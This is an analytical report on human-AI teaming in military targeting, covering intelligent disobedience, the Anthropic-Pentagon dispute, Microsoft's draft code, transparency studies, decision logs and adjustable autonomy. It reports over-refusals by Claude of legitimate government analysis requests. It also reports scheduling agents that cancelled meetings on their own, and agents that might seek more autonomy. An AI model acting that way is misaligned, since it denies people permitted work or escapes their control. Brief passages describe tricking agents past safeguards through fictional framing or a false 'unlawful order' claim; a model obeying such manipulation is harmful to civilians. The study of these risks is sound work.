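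An armed force would need to consider both an agent's independence, which the scale measures, and whether its action adds force, which is the concern of asymmetric authority. It would also need sharper boundaries between levels than Mirsky provides. At L1 the person is supposed to decide whether to accept a correction, yet Mirsky's example is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. Targeting software that changed a coordinate after the operator had dismissed the correction would redirect a strike.

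Mirsky recommends that researchers begin by assuming that the AI and its human teammates have the same objectives, and that they study guide robots before harder areas such as law enforcement. This assumption suits mistaken orders, since a commander who doesn't want to hit a hospital will probably welcome the interruption, but not unlawful ones, because a commander who wants to shoot prisoners does not share the software's objectives. The model also has no step for checking whether an instruction is lawful. Designers could add the law of war to the standing objectives, but the agent would then be opposing its commander instead of helping.

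Mirsky also warns that someone could exploit a system's capacity to disobey to make it override its own safeguards. Users already get around language models' restrictions by presenting harmful requests as fiction. An officer might similarly persuade an agent that its no-strike list was an unlawful order that it should disobey. Mirsky proposes a second layer of guardrails around the disobedience itself. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) treats the problem mathematically, partly as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. As with the hospital formula, someone would still have to supply realistic probabilities.

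### Anthropic and the Pentagon

When software refuses an order, it applies a decision someone made earlier. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic went to court in a dispute over who should make such decisions.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He said he was describing the models' weaknesses, not second-guessing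 the military, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said on 27 February that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, argued in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation and that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later traced the second claim to a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If his account is right, this is the Pentagon's strongest point, because no commander should have to phone a supplier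 during a battle.

Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage restrictions. She also found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once it was deployed. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. The day after the designation, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

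On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), wrote that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The two courts' views of the technology are fairly compatible, because a company that can't access a deployed model still decides how to train the next one.

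PJ Media also reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Anthropic later resolved these problems, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). From this description, the refusals look more like false alarms, in which software flags an analyst reading about an attack as someone planning one, than applications of the two contractual limits. Commanders have a legitimate interest in knowing about such failures before an operation. That is a good reason to test refusals before deployment and list the intended ones in the contract, but not to remove every limit.

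For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it for department work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Those limits are wider than the two limits in Lin's account.

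Seventeen former national security officials supported a rehearing. They warned that companies could not keep their safety commitments if the Pentagon could blacklist them over any safeguard it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon's supporters can reply that voters cannot remove a software company the way they can remove a government. If a few companies supply all the best models, their terms of service could limit how a country fights without any vote in its legislature.

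OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, says its Pentagon contracts also forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks companies should help inform decisions about such limits, "not make them alone", and that it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Legislation seems the better place for the most important limits, because commanders would then face the same rules whichever model they used. A company could still decline to sell a product it thought unready.

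### Microsoft's draft code

A draft code of conduct that Microsoft published in September 2026 forbids its in-house AI models from ever resisting correction or shutdown, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. A model must also fail a task rather than break a rule to complete it. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that Microsoft's absolute constraints, which cover matters such as weapons capable of mass harm, take priority over the policies of the operator (the organisation that deploys the model), which in turn take priority over the user's preferences. Microsoft wrote the code for general use, not for war. It plans to train future models on a revised version, so there is no evidence yet of how well they will follow it.

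Microsoft's draft code conflicts with the upper levels of Mirsky's scale. Mirsky imagines a warehouse robot that breaks through a fence to carry explosives away from a fire. If its rules required it to stay inside the fence, a robot that followed Microsoft's code would have to obey, even if people were in danger. This prevents some rescues, but it makes the robot more predictable and means an attacker gains less by faking an emergency.

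A model that puts human control first can still refuse a strike that breaks a rule, but it can't stop the commander from switching it off and using another weapon. In the hospital case, this lets an honest commander proceed despite a false alarm, but it also lets a criminal one proceed despite a sound refusal. Protection against unlawful orders would therefore still depend on other people finding out and stepping in.

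On the ship, failing the task could mean letting the missile through. A navy would have to make sure shooting down an incoming missile never broke one of the model's rules. Because Microsoft's absolute constraints outrank the operator's policies, Microsoft would also keep a limited veto of the kind Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. An armed force that wanted this design without a company's veto would have to write the top layer of rules itself.

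## What must humans and AI agents tell each other, and what must be recorded?

If software holds a strike because the target might be a hospital, the officer who reviews the hold needs to know which map the software used and how old it is. If the officer lifts the hold because the hospital has moved, the software needs that fact too. Experiments suggest that people often decide better when they can see more of an AI agent's reasoning. But most of the improvement comes from accepting more good advice, and very little from rejecting bad advice.

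### What each side has to supply

An AI agent that recommends an action should show its aim, the sources and age of its data, its confidence, and what would change its answer.

People easily misread a machine whose aim they don't know. In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025) had people work with a robot in a simulated earthquake rescue. When the robot stood still in a doorway to shelter from an earthquake about to start, some participants thought it was doing nothing.

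The age of the data can matter even more. On 28 February 2026 a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. CNN's sources, cited by Military Times, said US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. A date beside the target would have given a reviewer a reason to ask for a newer image, though it would not have revealed the school itself. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, would require every recommendation to include a justification that staff can trace to the data sources.

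Confidence scores are more useful when they cover the alternatives as well as the preferred answer. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) sketches a display for an officer who protects a military camp. In one example, the software gives similar scores to two activities, "playing" and "running", and a lower score to "digging", which is still plausible. Showing only "playing" would hide the possibility that someone is burying a bomb.

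A reviewer who knows which facts would change the answer knows what to check. If software classifies a vehicle as a rocket launcher mainly because of its length, a photograph from the side may settle whether it is one. In the strike that Maathuis and Cools simulated, the AI agent supplies "counterfactual graphs" for this purpose, which show how the result would change if the facts were different. The operator in turn marks ethical constraints and civilian sites that the attack might affect.

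The human needs to tell the agent their intent, their constraints and their reasons for any override. Suppose a commander wants a launcher destroyed so that ambulances can use the road beside it. If the agent is given only the target, it may recommend a bomb that also destroys the road. The commander's staff may also have heard something by radio that nobody entered into the system.

The reason for an override is easy to leave out of the record because the decision takes effect without it. But an entry of "rejected" alone could mean that the officer had a newer photograph, thought the identification was wrong, or wanted to save the missile for something else. Engineers should improve the data feed in the first case, examine the software in the second, and leave both alone in the third. Choosing a reason from a short menu would take only seconds, though people may not choose carefully. In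 the rescue experiment, four participants who had sent the robot an explanation said they had simply picked the top option on the menu.

### The three levels of agent transparency

Military researchers often use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, to decide what an agent should display. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory. They define transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model has three levels, which a hypothetical supply robot can illustrate:

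- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. The robot shows that it intends to reach a bridge by the northern road.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it has considered. The southern road may be mined, and the supplies must arrive before dark.
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, including the chance of success and the uncertainty. The robot expects to arrive in 40 minutes with an 80% chance of getting through, but it has no recent images of the last two kilometres.

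The levels are based on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together, and project what will happen next. In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues allow an interface to skip one, so an operator in a hurry might see only the proposed action and its likely result. Skipping level 2 is more suitable for choosing a route than for deciding on a strike, because a reviewer would learn from level 2 that an identification relies on an old photograph.

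Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency always to increase trust, since an operator who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They also expected more information to increase the operator's workload, though good graphics could reduce it. A later paper, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, argues that when agents act as teammates, they and the humans they work with need to be transparent to each other.

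### What happens when people see more

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions. For each mission they had 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, with advice from software that was wrong a quarter of the time. The display showed roughly level 1 in half of the missions and all three levels in the other half, including which factors the software had counted and how it had scored them. With all three levels, an attentive student could see, for example, that the software had overlooked rain on one vehicle's path.

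With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They did not reject wrong advice more often, even though the screen showed the evidence of the error. The display improved their overall accuracy but also made them more inclined to agree with the software.

Results vary in other studies. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested displays for a robot that accompanies soldiers and found no difference in situation awareness or workload. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* studied collision avoidance at sea and found effects on awareness and performance but not on workload. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* cut the time for each decision from 25 seconds to 12. People became less accurate, but the fuller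 display still helped.

Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. A particular display may still help, because "transparency" covers very different displays and the average is a poor guide to any one of them. An armed force should therefore test its own display on its own staff. Such tests seem to be rare, judging by the title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025).

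Most of these displays combine extra information with a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separated their effects. Recommendations made people faster and more accurate, but worse at telling whether the information on the screen was correct. This is another reason to let analysts study the evidence before they see a recommendation, at least when their main job is to catch errors.

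### A system that was 90% confident and 25% right

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the identifications it marks as 90% certain should be correct.

In 2021, an experimental US Air Force system was far less accurate than its confidence indicated. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the system first received data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy was about 25%, but its confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data.

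A reviewer who believed the confidence figure would have expected 10 errors in 100 identifications, but there were about 75. A rule that allowed action only above 85% confidence would have blocked none of these errors if every identification scored near 90%. The same software produced the identification and the score, and the change of viewpoint made both unreliable. An agent should therefore also report whether it has been tested in the conditions it is working in. A notice that nobody had tested the system from this angle would have been more useful than the score.

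Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone find the wrong answers. This happens, for example, when software that is right 75% of the time marks every answer "75%".

The experiment with 131 students also tested more informative labels. About half of the students saw whether the software was "highly" confident (90%) or "somewhat" confident (60%). These students caught more errors when the software was less confident, but they also rejected more good advice, and overall they did no better than students without labels. The paper discusses an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it. A low-confidence label is easiest to use when it means the advice is probably wrong, but at 60% the person still has to check the evidence.

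*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested warnings that told participants to take their time and check the display when their trust was inappropriate. The warnings did not make participants' use of the advice any more accurate.

### Combining two opinions

Maathuis and Cools want joint decisions to reflect the confidence of both human and machine. Suppose that software is 90% confident that a vehicle is a rocket launcher, and an analyst is 70% confident that it is a bus. If the two judgements are independent and both kinds of vehicle were equally likely beforehand, the odds that it is a launcher are:

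(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 3.9

That is a probability of about 79%, so the pair would treat the vehicle as a launcher. But if the software is right only 60% of the time in these conditions, the correct calculation is:

(0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.64

The probability falls to 39%, so the vehicle is more likely to be a bus. The analyst was well calibrated and right to doubt the software, but the software's answer prevailed because its confidence was too high.

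An overconfident person can do the same damage. If an officer is 95% sure that a building is a depot, and software is 80% confident that it is a clinic, the formula gives an 83% chance of a depot. If the officer is right in only 65% of such judgements, the true figure is 32%. Armed forces could measure overconfidence in exercises by asking officers to state their confidence and then scoring their answers.

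The formula also fails if the analyst has already seen the software's answer, because it then counts some of the same evidence twice. Analysts should therefore record their own judgement first. The weights should be based on each party's track record in similar conditions rather than its stated confidence. Where no such record exists, it is better to resolve a disagreement by getting another image than by using the formula.

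### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations led people to accept more of the correct advice, 74.6% compared with 69.9% without explanations. The explanations did not help people override wrong advice. People overrode it in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

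The system based its advice on a photograph and a list of specifications. Participants who could see what it had concluded from each accepted more of its advice, whether right or wrong. This happened only when the two assessments agreed. In those cases, people overrode 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the assessments. The researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could contain the same mistakes. A targeting display that reads "imagery and signals agree" could similarly mislead an officer if one model has interpreted both.

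Showing participants the two assessments made almost no difference when the assessments conflicted. Participants could see the disagreement but had no explanation of what it implied about the advice.

Greater acceptance still improved results, because the advice was usually right. Per 100 decisions, showing the two assessments led people to accept about four more pieces of correct advice and miss between one and two more errors. If people behaved the same way with software that was right only 25% of the time, like the Air Force system, the same display would do harm, because they would accept about one more piece of correct advice and miss about five more errors.

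Access to the underlying evidence looks more promising. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Two source documents were one click away in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly rated the documents as the most useful information, whether the system was right or wrong. They opened the documents less often when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the system less relied more on the documents.

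In an early trial of that experiment, some participants read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI system. The researchers then changed the task and set a five-minute time limit to make people engage with the system. In a targeting staff, however, such close reading would often be desirable. Commands should put the original image or report beside the recommendation rather than behind a link, because in earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened linked sources only 22–28% of the time.

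### Learning to work with a robot

Explanations might do more good over time, as people learn how a machine behaves. In the model by Maathuis and Cools, human expertise *H* changes at the rate:

Ḣ = α₁F<sub>HA</sub> − β₁C

Here F<sub>HA</sub> is the feedback the person gets from the AI agent, C is the person's mental workload, and α₁ and β₁ set how much each counts. Feedback adds to expertise and workload reduces it. In a similar equation, the agent's competence grows with human feedback and shrinks as the environment becomes more volatile.

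The earthquake experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues tested the human half of this idea. Its 45 participants, some from the Netherlands Defence Academy, searched for victims with a robot that could sense coming earthquakes. They had to learn that mud slowed the robot down. One group could learn only from the robot's behaviour. The other also received explanations, instructions and prompts to reflect, until they showed that they had understood.

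The structured lessons improved understanding. Eighteen of the 23 people who took them learned to recognise that an earthquake was coming, compared with eight of the 22 in the other group. Twenty knew where to shelter, compared with nine in the other group.

The team's results improved much less. Earthquakes hit people in the structured group 8.5 times on average, against 11.1, but no other performance measure differed significantly. Every team completed the mission, so the researchers could not compare the number of victims saved. The structured group also reported a higher mental load, 9.7 on a 20-point scale against 6.6. In the equation above, that extra load would cancel some of the benefit of the feedback. Van den Bosch and colleagues think longer training might produce better results. This is plausible, but their experiment was too short to show it.

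A robot can also bring experience from one team to the next. *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* (2026) used the same simulation software and gave a robot a stored memory of earlier teamwork. Rescue success rose from 25.7% to 41.3%, with the largest gains at the start. People can inspect the memory, which matters for oversight because the robot could also carry over bad habits.

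### What belongs in a decision log

After the strike on the school in Minab, more than 120 Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Two weeks later, Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation. A good decision log would let an investigator answer both questions quickly.

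| What to record | Details | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The version and date of each map, image and database entry, with a saved copy | Whether the information was out of date |
| Software | The model version, its settings and its delegated authority | Whether testers had approved this version for this task |
| Recommendations | The exact display, including confidence and rejected alternatives | What the reviewer had to work with |
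| Alerts and checks | Every alert, and every check that found nothing | Whether the software missed a clinic or never looked for one |
| Viewing | Who opened each item, when and for how long | Whether a warning reached someone who could act on it |
| Human decisions | Orders, approvals, changes and overrides, with reasons | What people knew and why they acted |
| Outcome | What the weapon hit, and later corrections | Whether the advice was right and the confidence justified |

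The saved copies are essential because staff will update the databases. If they add a clinic to a map the day after a strike, an investigator who opens the current version may wrongly conclude that everyone ignored the clinic. The log should also mark any text that AI wrote, so later readers know to check it against the original source.

In a hypothetical case, software nominates a building as a target at 14:02, using a map from March. At 14:05 a second check finds a clinic there on a newer map and raises an alert. The alert appears on a planner's screen at 14:06, but another window covers it after three seconds. It never appears on the commander's screen, and the commander approves the strike at 14:11. If the log recorded only the alert and the approval, the commander would appear to have ignored a warning. A full log, including what each screen displayed, would show that the warning never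 reached the commander and that the command should change how it routes alerts.

Investigators also need to know who was supposed to see the alert. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees what, and a command could store the completed template with the log. The computers' clocks must also agree. If the planner's computer runs six minutes fast and the commander's is correct, an alert that arrived less than six minutes before the approval will appear to have arrived after it.

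Viewing times alone don't prove that an officer paid attention, and some officers will leave files open just to look diligent once they know that investigators check the times. A short written reason is better evidence of thought if it mentions something specific to the target. A court may later rely on the log, so someone outside the unit should hold a copy that the unit can't alter.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes a model's written reasoning a less complete record of how it reached its advice. Investigators should be able to rerun the same model version on the saved data, changing one input at a time. If removing the old map changes the recommendation, that is good evidence that the map mattered, whatever the written reasoning contains.

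## How should authority shift between human and AI agent as conditions change?

Under adjustable autonomy, a search drone might choose its own routes in clear weather but have to ask a human about each one in fog. In experiments, people generally did better when software took over part of their work at busy moments. Returning that work to them is riskier. Maathuis and Cools put adjustable autonomy at the centre of their model of a strike-planning cell, but their equation for it doesn't match their own policy.

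### Asking, acting and buying time

An agent that is unsure can ask a person or decide by itself, and either choice can cause problems when other people are waiting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes both problems in software assistants at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had an assistant that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. At first, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then had the assistants decide alone if the user didn't answer within five minutes. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

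Scerri and colleagues replaced these single handovers with sequences that the agent plans in advance. A sequence can pass a decision back and forth, and it can include steps that buy time, such as one longer postponement. They value an answer that arrives at time *t* as:

value = quality of the decision − cost of waiting until *t*

The agent averages this over the chances of getting an answer at each moment and picks the best sequence. In an invented example, an agent in a planning cell needs to know whether a strike would cut a hospital's data link. The legal adviser's decision is worth 10 points and the agent's own is worth 4. Each minute of waiting subtracts one point. The adviser has a 60% chance of answering within five minutes, and answers within that time take two minutes on average.

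- If the agent decides at once, the value is 4.
- If it asks, waits five minutes and then decides alone, the value is 0.6 × (10 − 2) + 0.4 × (4 − 5) = 4.4.
- If it asks, and after five minutes postpones the strike by ten minutes at a cost of one point, the adviser has a 90% chance of answering during the extra time, when waiting costs nothing more. The value rises to about 6.2.

If every minute of waiting subtracted five points, as it might with an incoming missile, deciding at once would be by far the best choice.

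The team reports that the improved assistants ran around the clock for months and made thousands of these decisions sensibly. Users still wanted guarantees, so the team let them forbid particular actions outright. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using the same methods for today's AI agents, which would also have to consider whether an action is reversible. The paper also warns that an agent can predict how its behaviour will affect the authority people give it later, and that gaining autonomy should not replace respect for the limits a user has chosen.

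### Six quantities and five loops

Maathuis and Cools built their model with system dynamics, a method that treats a system as a set of quantities called stocks. An equation for each stock gives the rate at which it rises or falls.

| Stock | Starting value | Rate of change | Meaning of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expertise, H | 0.50 | α₁F<sub>HA</sub> − β₁C | Feedback from the agent adds to expertise, and mental workload reduces it |
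| AI competence, A | 0.40 | α₂F<sub>AH</sub> − β₂σ | Feedback from the person adds to competence, and a volatile environment reduces it |
| Shared situation awareness, S | 0.25 | γ₁F<sub>sync</sub> − γ₂Δ<sub>obs</sub> | Updates between the two add to it, and gaps in what either one knows reduce it |
| Trust calibration, T | 0.40 | δ₁PG − δ₂EQ | PG compares the agent's competence with the person's; the EQ term is supposed to prevent reliance on poorly justified advice |
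| AI authority, U | 0.20 | k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ | Trust and shared awareness raise authority, and uncertainty lowers it |
| Cognitive load, C | 0.30 | θ₁TR − θ₂(1 − U) | TR is the rate at which tasks arrive, and 1 − U is the share of work the person still does |

Here σ is the uncertainty in the environment, and the α, β, γ, δ, k and θ terms are weights. Maathuis and Cools give values only for the three weights in the authority equation, so nobody can reproduce the whole simulation from the paper.

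Five feedback loops connect the stocks. Two of them reinforce a change and three counteract it:

- Co-learning (R1): better explanations from the agent make both parties learn faster.
- Trust and performance (R2): an agent that exceeds expectations gets more authority and may use more data, which can improve its performance further.
- Adjustable autonomy (B1): when uncertainty grows, the agent's authority falls.
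- Multi-layered control (B2): more authority for the agent brings more reviews and explanations.
- Cognitive load safety (B3): too much workload for the person reduces the agent's authority and the flow of tasks.

### The strike on the coastal city

Uncertainty is fairly high (0.35) when the cell begins its hour of planning, because the cyberattack on the air defences might also cut hospital data links. The agent's explanations score 0.75 for quality, and the operator's notes on civilian sites and ethical limits score 0.65. Under the cell's policy, authority may rise only as trust and shared awareness converge, and it must fall whenever uncertainty rises sharply.

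In the first half hour, the operator and agent both become more competent, and their understandings of the situation converge. The agent is cautiously given more authority, while the operator's workload stays below the danger level. The proportionality score, which weighs military advantage against civilian harm, remains slightly positive.

Then trust collapses faster than the oversight loop can reduce the agent's authority, and the agent abruptly loses it. The military advantage turns negative while the expected harm stays high. The score is positive for only about 26 of the window's 60 minutes (44%), so the cell has to delay, replan or abandon the strike.

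Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective, partly because it reproduces the behaviour prescribed in doctrine, including less autonomy under uncertainty. The printed equation is a good reason to doubt this.

### Does authority fall when uncertainty rises?

With the paper's weights, the authority equation is:

dU/dt = 0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ

A positive result means the agent is gaining authority. The table shows results for the starting values and some less favourable ones, calculated from the printed equation without rerunning the simulation.

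| Situation | T | S | σ | dU/dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the hour | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.18 |
| Uncertainty jumps to 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.00 | +0.0175 |
| Trust falls to zero | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Trust halves and uncertainty jumps to 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.0725 |

The agent keeps gaining authority, only more slowly, even when uncertainty almost triples to 1, presumably its maximum. This contradicts the policy that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes. The weight on uncertainty, k₃, is too small at 0.25. With trust and shared awareness at their starting values, it would have to exceed about 0.38 for authority to fall when uncertainty doubles to 0.70.

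The collapse of trust doesn't explain the loss of authority either. If trust fell to zero while shared awareness stayed at its starting value, authority would stop rising but not fall. In the paper's description, shared awareness improves during the first half hour, which would push authority up. Under the printed equation, authority can therefore drop abruptly only if shared awareness falls below 0.25, trust becomes negative, or uncertainty rises above 0.35.

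The unpublished code may well contain additional limits. The results mention an "autonomy clamp" that caps civilian harm, but the equations don't include one. The workload loop could also cut authority, although the printed authority equation has no workload term. If such rules produced the withdrawal, they are the most important part of the model, and readers need to see them.

The equation also lacks a unit of time. At a rate of 0.18 per hour, authority would rise from 0.20 to 0.38 by the end of the planning window. At 0.18 per minute, the agent would have full authority in less than five minutes. Maathuis and Cools suggest connecting σ to a live feed of risk data in future versions. This would help little with the present weights, because the agent would keep gaining authority during most of the alarms.

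### Other problems with the equations

The equation subtracts EQ, so if EQ means explanation quality, as the case description suggests, better explanations reduce trust. Maathuis and Cools intend the opposite. They may have meant EQ to measure a shortfall in explanation quality, which would make the minus sign correct. The definition of PG is also unclear. If it is the agent's competence minus the person's, it starts at −0.10, and trust would begin to fall in the first minute. The collapse of trust could then be partly an artefact of how the terms are defined.

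The stock called trust calibration also behaves like an amount of trust. The paper describes a value of 0.40 as "cautious", and a higher value always gives the agent more authority. But an operator who correctly distrusts a bad agent is well calibrated too, and in that case the agent should lose authority.

The sign in the workload equation also looks wrong. The equation subtracts the share of work that the person still does by hand, so more manual work lowers the person's mental load. This matters for the safety loop, which takes authority away from the agent when the person is overloaded. The loop relieves the person under the printed sign, but in reality it could add to their load. If ten tasks arrive each hour and the agent's share falls from six to two, the person has eight tasks instead of four, and the flow of tasks must halve to bring them back to four. The best argument for the loop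 is that an agent with less authority needs less supervision, which might save more effort than the extra tasks take. The model can't be used to check this because it includes no equation for the oversight loop.

The simulation is built so that military advantage depends partly on the agent's authority. When the agent loses authority, the strike becomes less valuable and its proportionality score drops. But shutting down an air-defence network for an hour helps the approaching aircraft equally whether a person or an agent planned it. A slower planning cell might miss its chance, which would be a reason to model time. As it stands, the simulation can't show that delegating more to AI makes a strike easier to justify, because that result follows from its assumptions.

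Maathuis and Cools used no field data and chose the starting values for a hypothetical case, so the 44% reflects how their assumptions interact and is not an estimate of how often a real cell would fail.

### What the model shows about delay

The model is still useful for illustrating delay in a feedback loop. People can lose confidence in an agent within seconds of seeing a bad mistake, while a formal review of its authority takes longer. Until that review is complete, the agent has more authority than anyone thinks it should. The eventual correction may be so large that it leaves the staff with a backlog.

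Suppose a cell reviews its agent's authority every ten minutes, and the agent passes on a recommendation every 30 seconds. If an operator discovers a serious error just after a review, another 20 recommendations may go through before the next one. Reviewing every two minutes would reduce this to four, but the staff would do little else. A better rule would suspend the agent's authority immediately after certain events, such as the agent failing to identify a hospital, and leave the full review until afterwards.

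Changing authority has drawbacks of its own, which the weighted sum in the authority equation leaves out. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an experiment by Cummings and colleagues in which software replanned the work of several uncrewed vehicles at three rates. Rapid replanning gave the operator a high workload and made the whole system perform worse.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats each switch of control as a decision to optimise. Its method uses past behaviour to estimate how likely the person is to override the machine, then calculates when the benefits of human intervention outweigh its drawbacks. In a test of keeping a small drone at the right altitude, the method scored better on this trade-off than permanent human or machine control. Altitude errors are easy to measure, but a planning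 cell would have to put a number on the harm from a wrongly approved strike before it could use the same calculation.

### When software takes over from a busy person

The workload loop in the model works in the opposite direction to the approach in most research on adaptive automation, where software takes on more work when a person is struggling. In that research, the trigger can be a drop in the person's performance, a physiological signal, a prediction from a model of the task, or an event such as an incoming missile.

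In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 young adults ran simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They had to identify targets in a drone's view, steer a ground robot past obstacles, answer radio messages and press a key whenever a symbol on the map changed position, which happened eight times per mission.

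In some missions, participants had no help. In others, software took over identifying targets halfway through. In the adaptive missions, it took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes on the map. The table gives results for the second half of each mission, except for workload, which participants rated at the end.

| Measure | No help | Help for everyone at half-time | Help only after poor performance |
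|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Help from the software made a large difference, but the extra benefit of adaptive help is much less certain. The paper reports the improvement in noticing changes as 54% in one passage and 34% in another. Its printed scores show that participants noticed about 2.3 of the last four changes instead of 1.7, an improvement of about 35%.

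A bigger problem with the comparison is that in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, the help came on at the same moment as in the missions where everybody got it. Participants received almost identical treatment in both conditions, so it is hard to see how adapting to the individual could have produced the difference. The software also kept the task until the mission ended, so the experiment did not test what happens when a person has to take it back.

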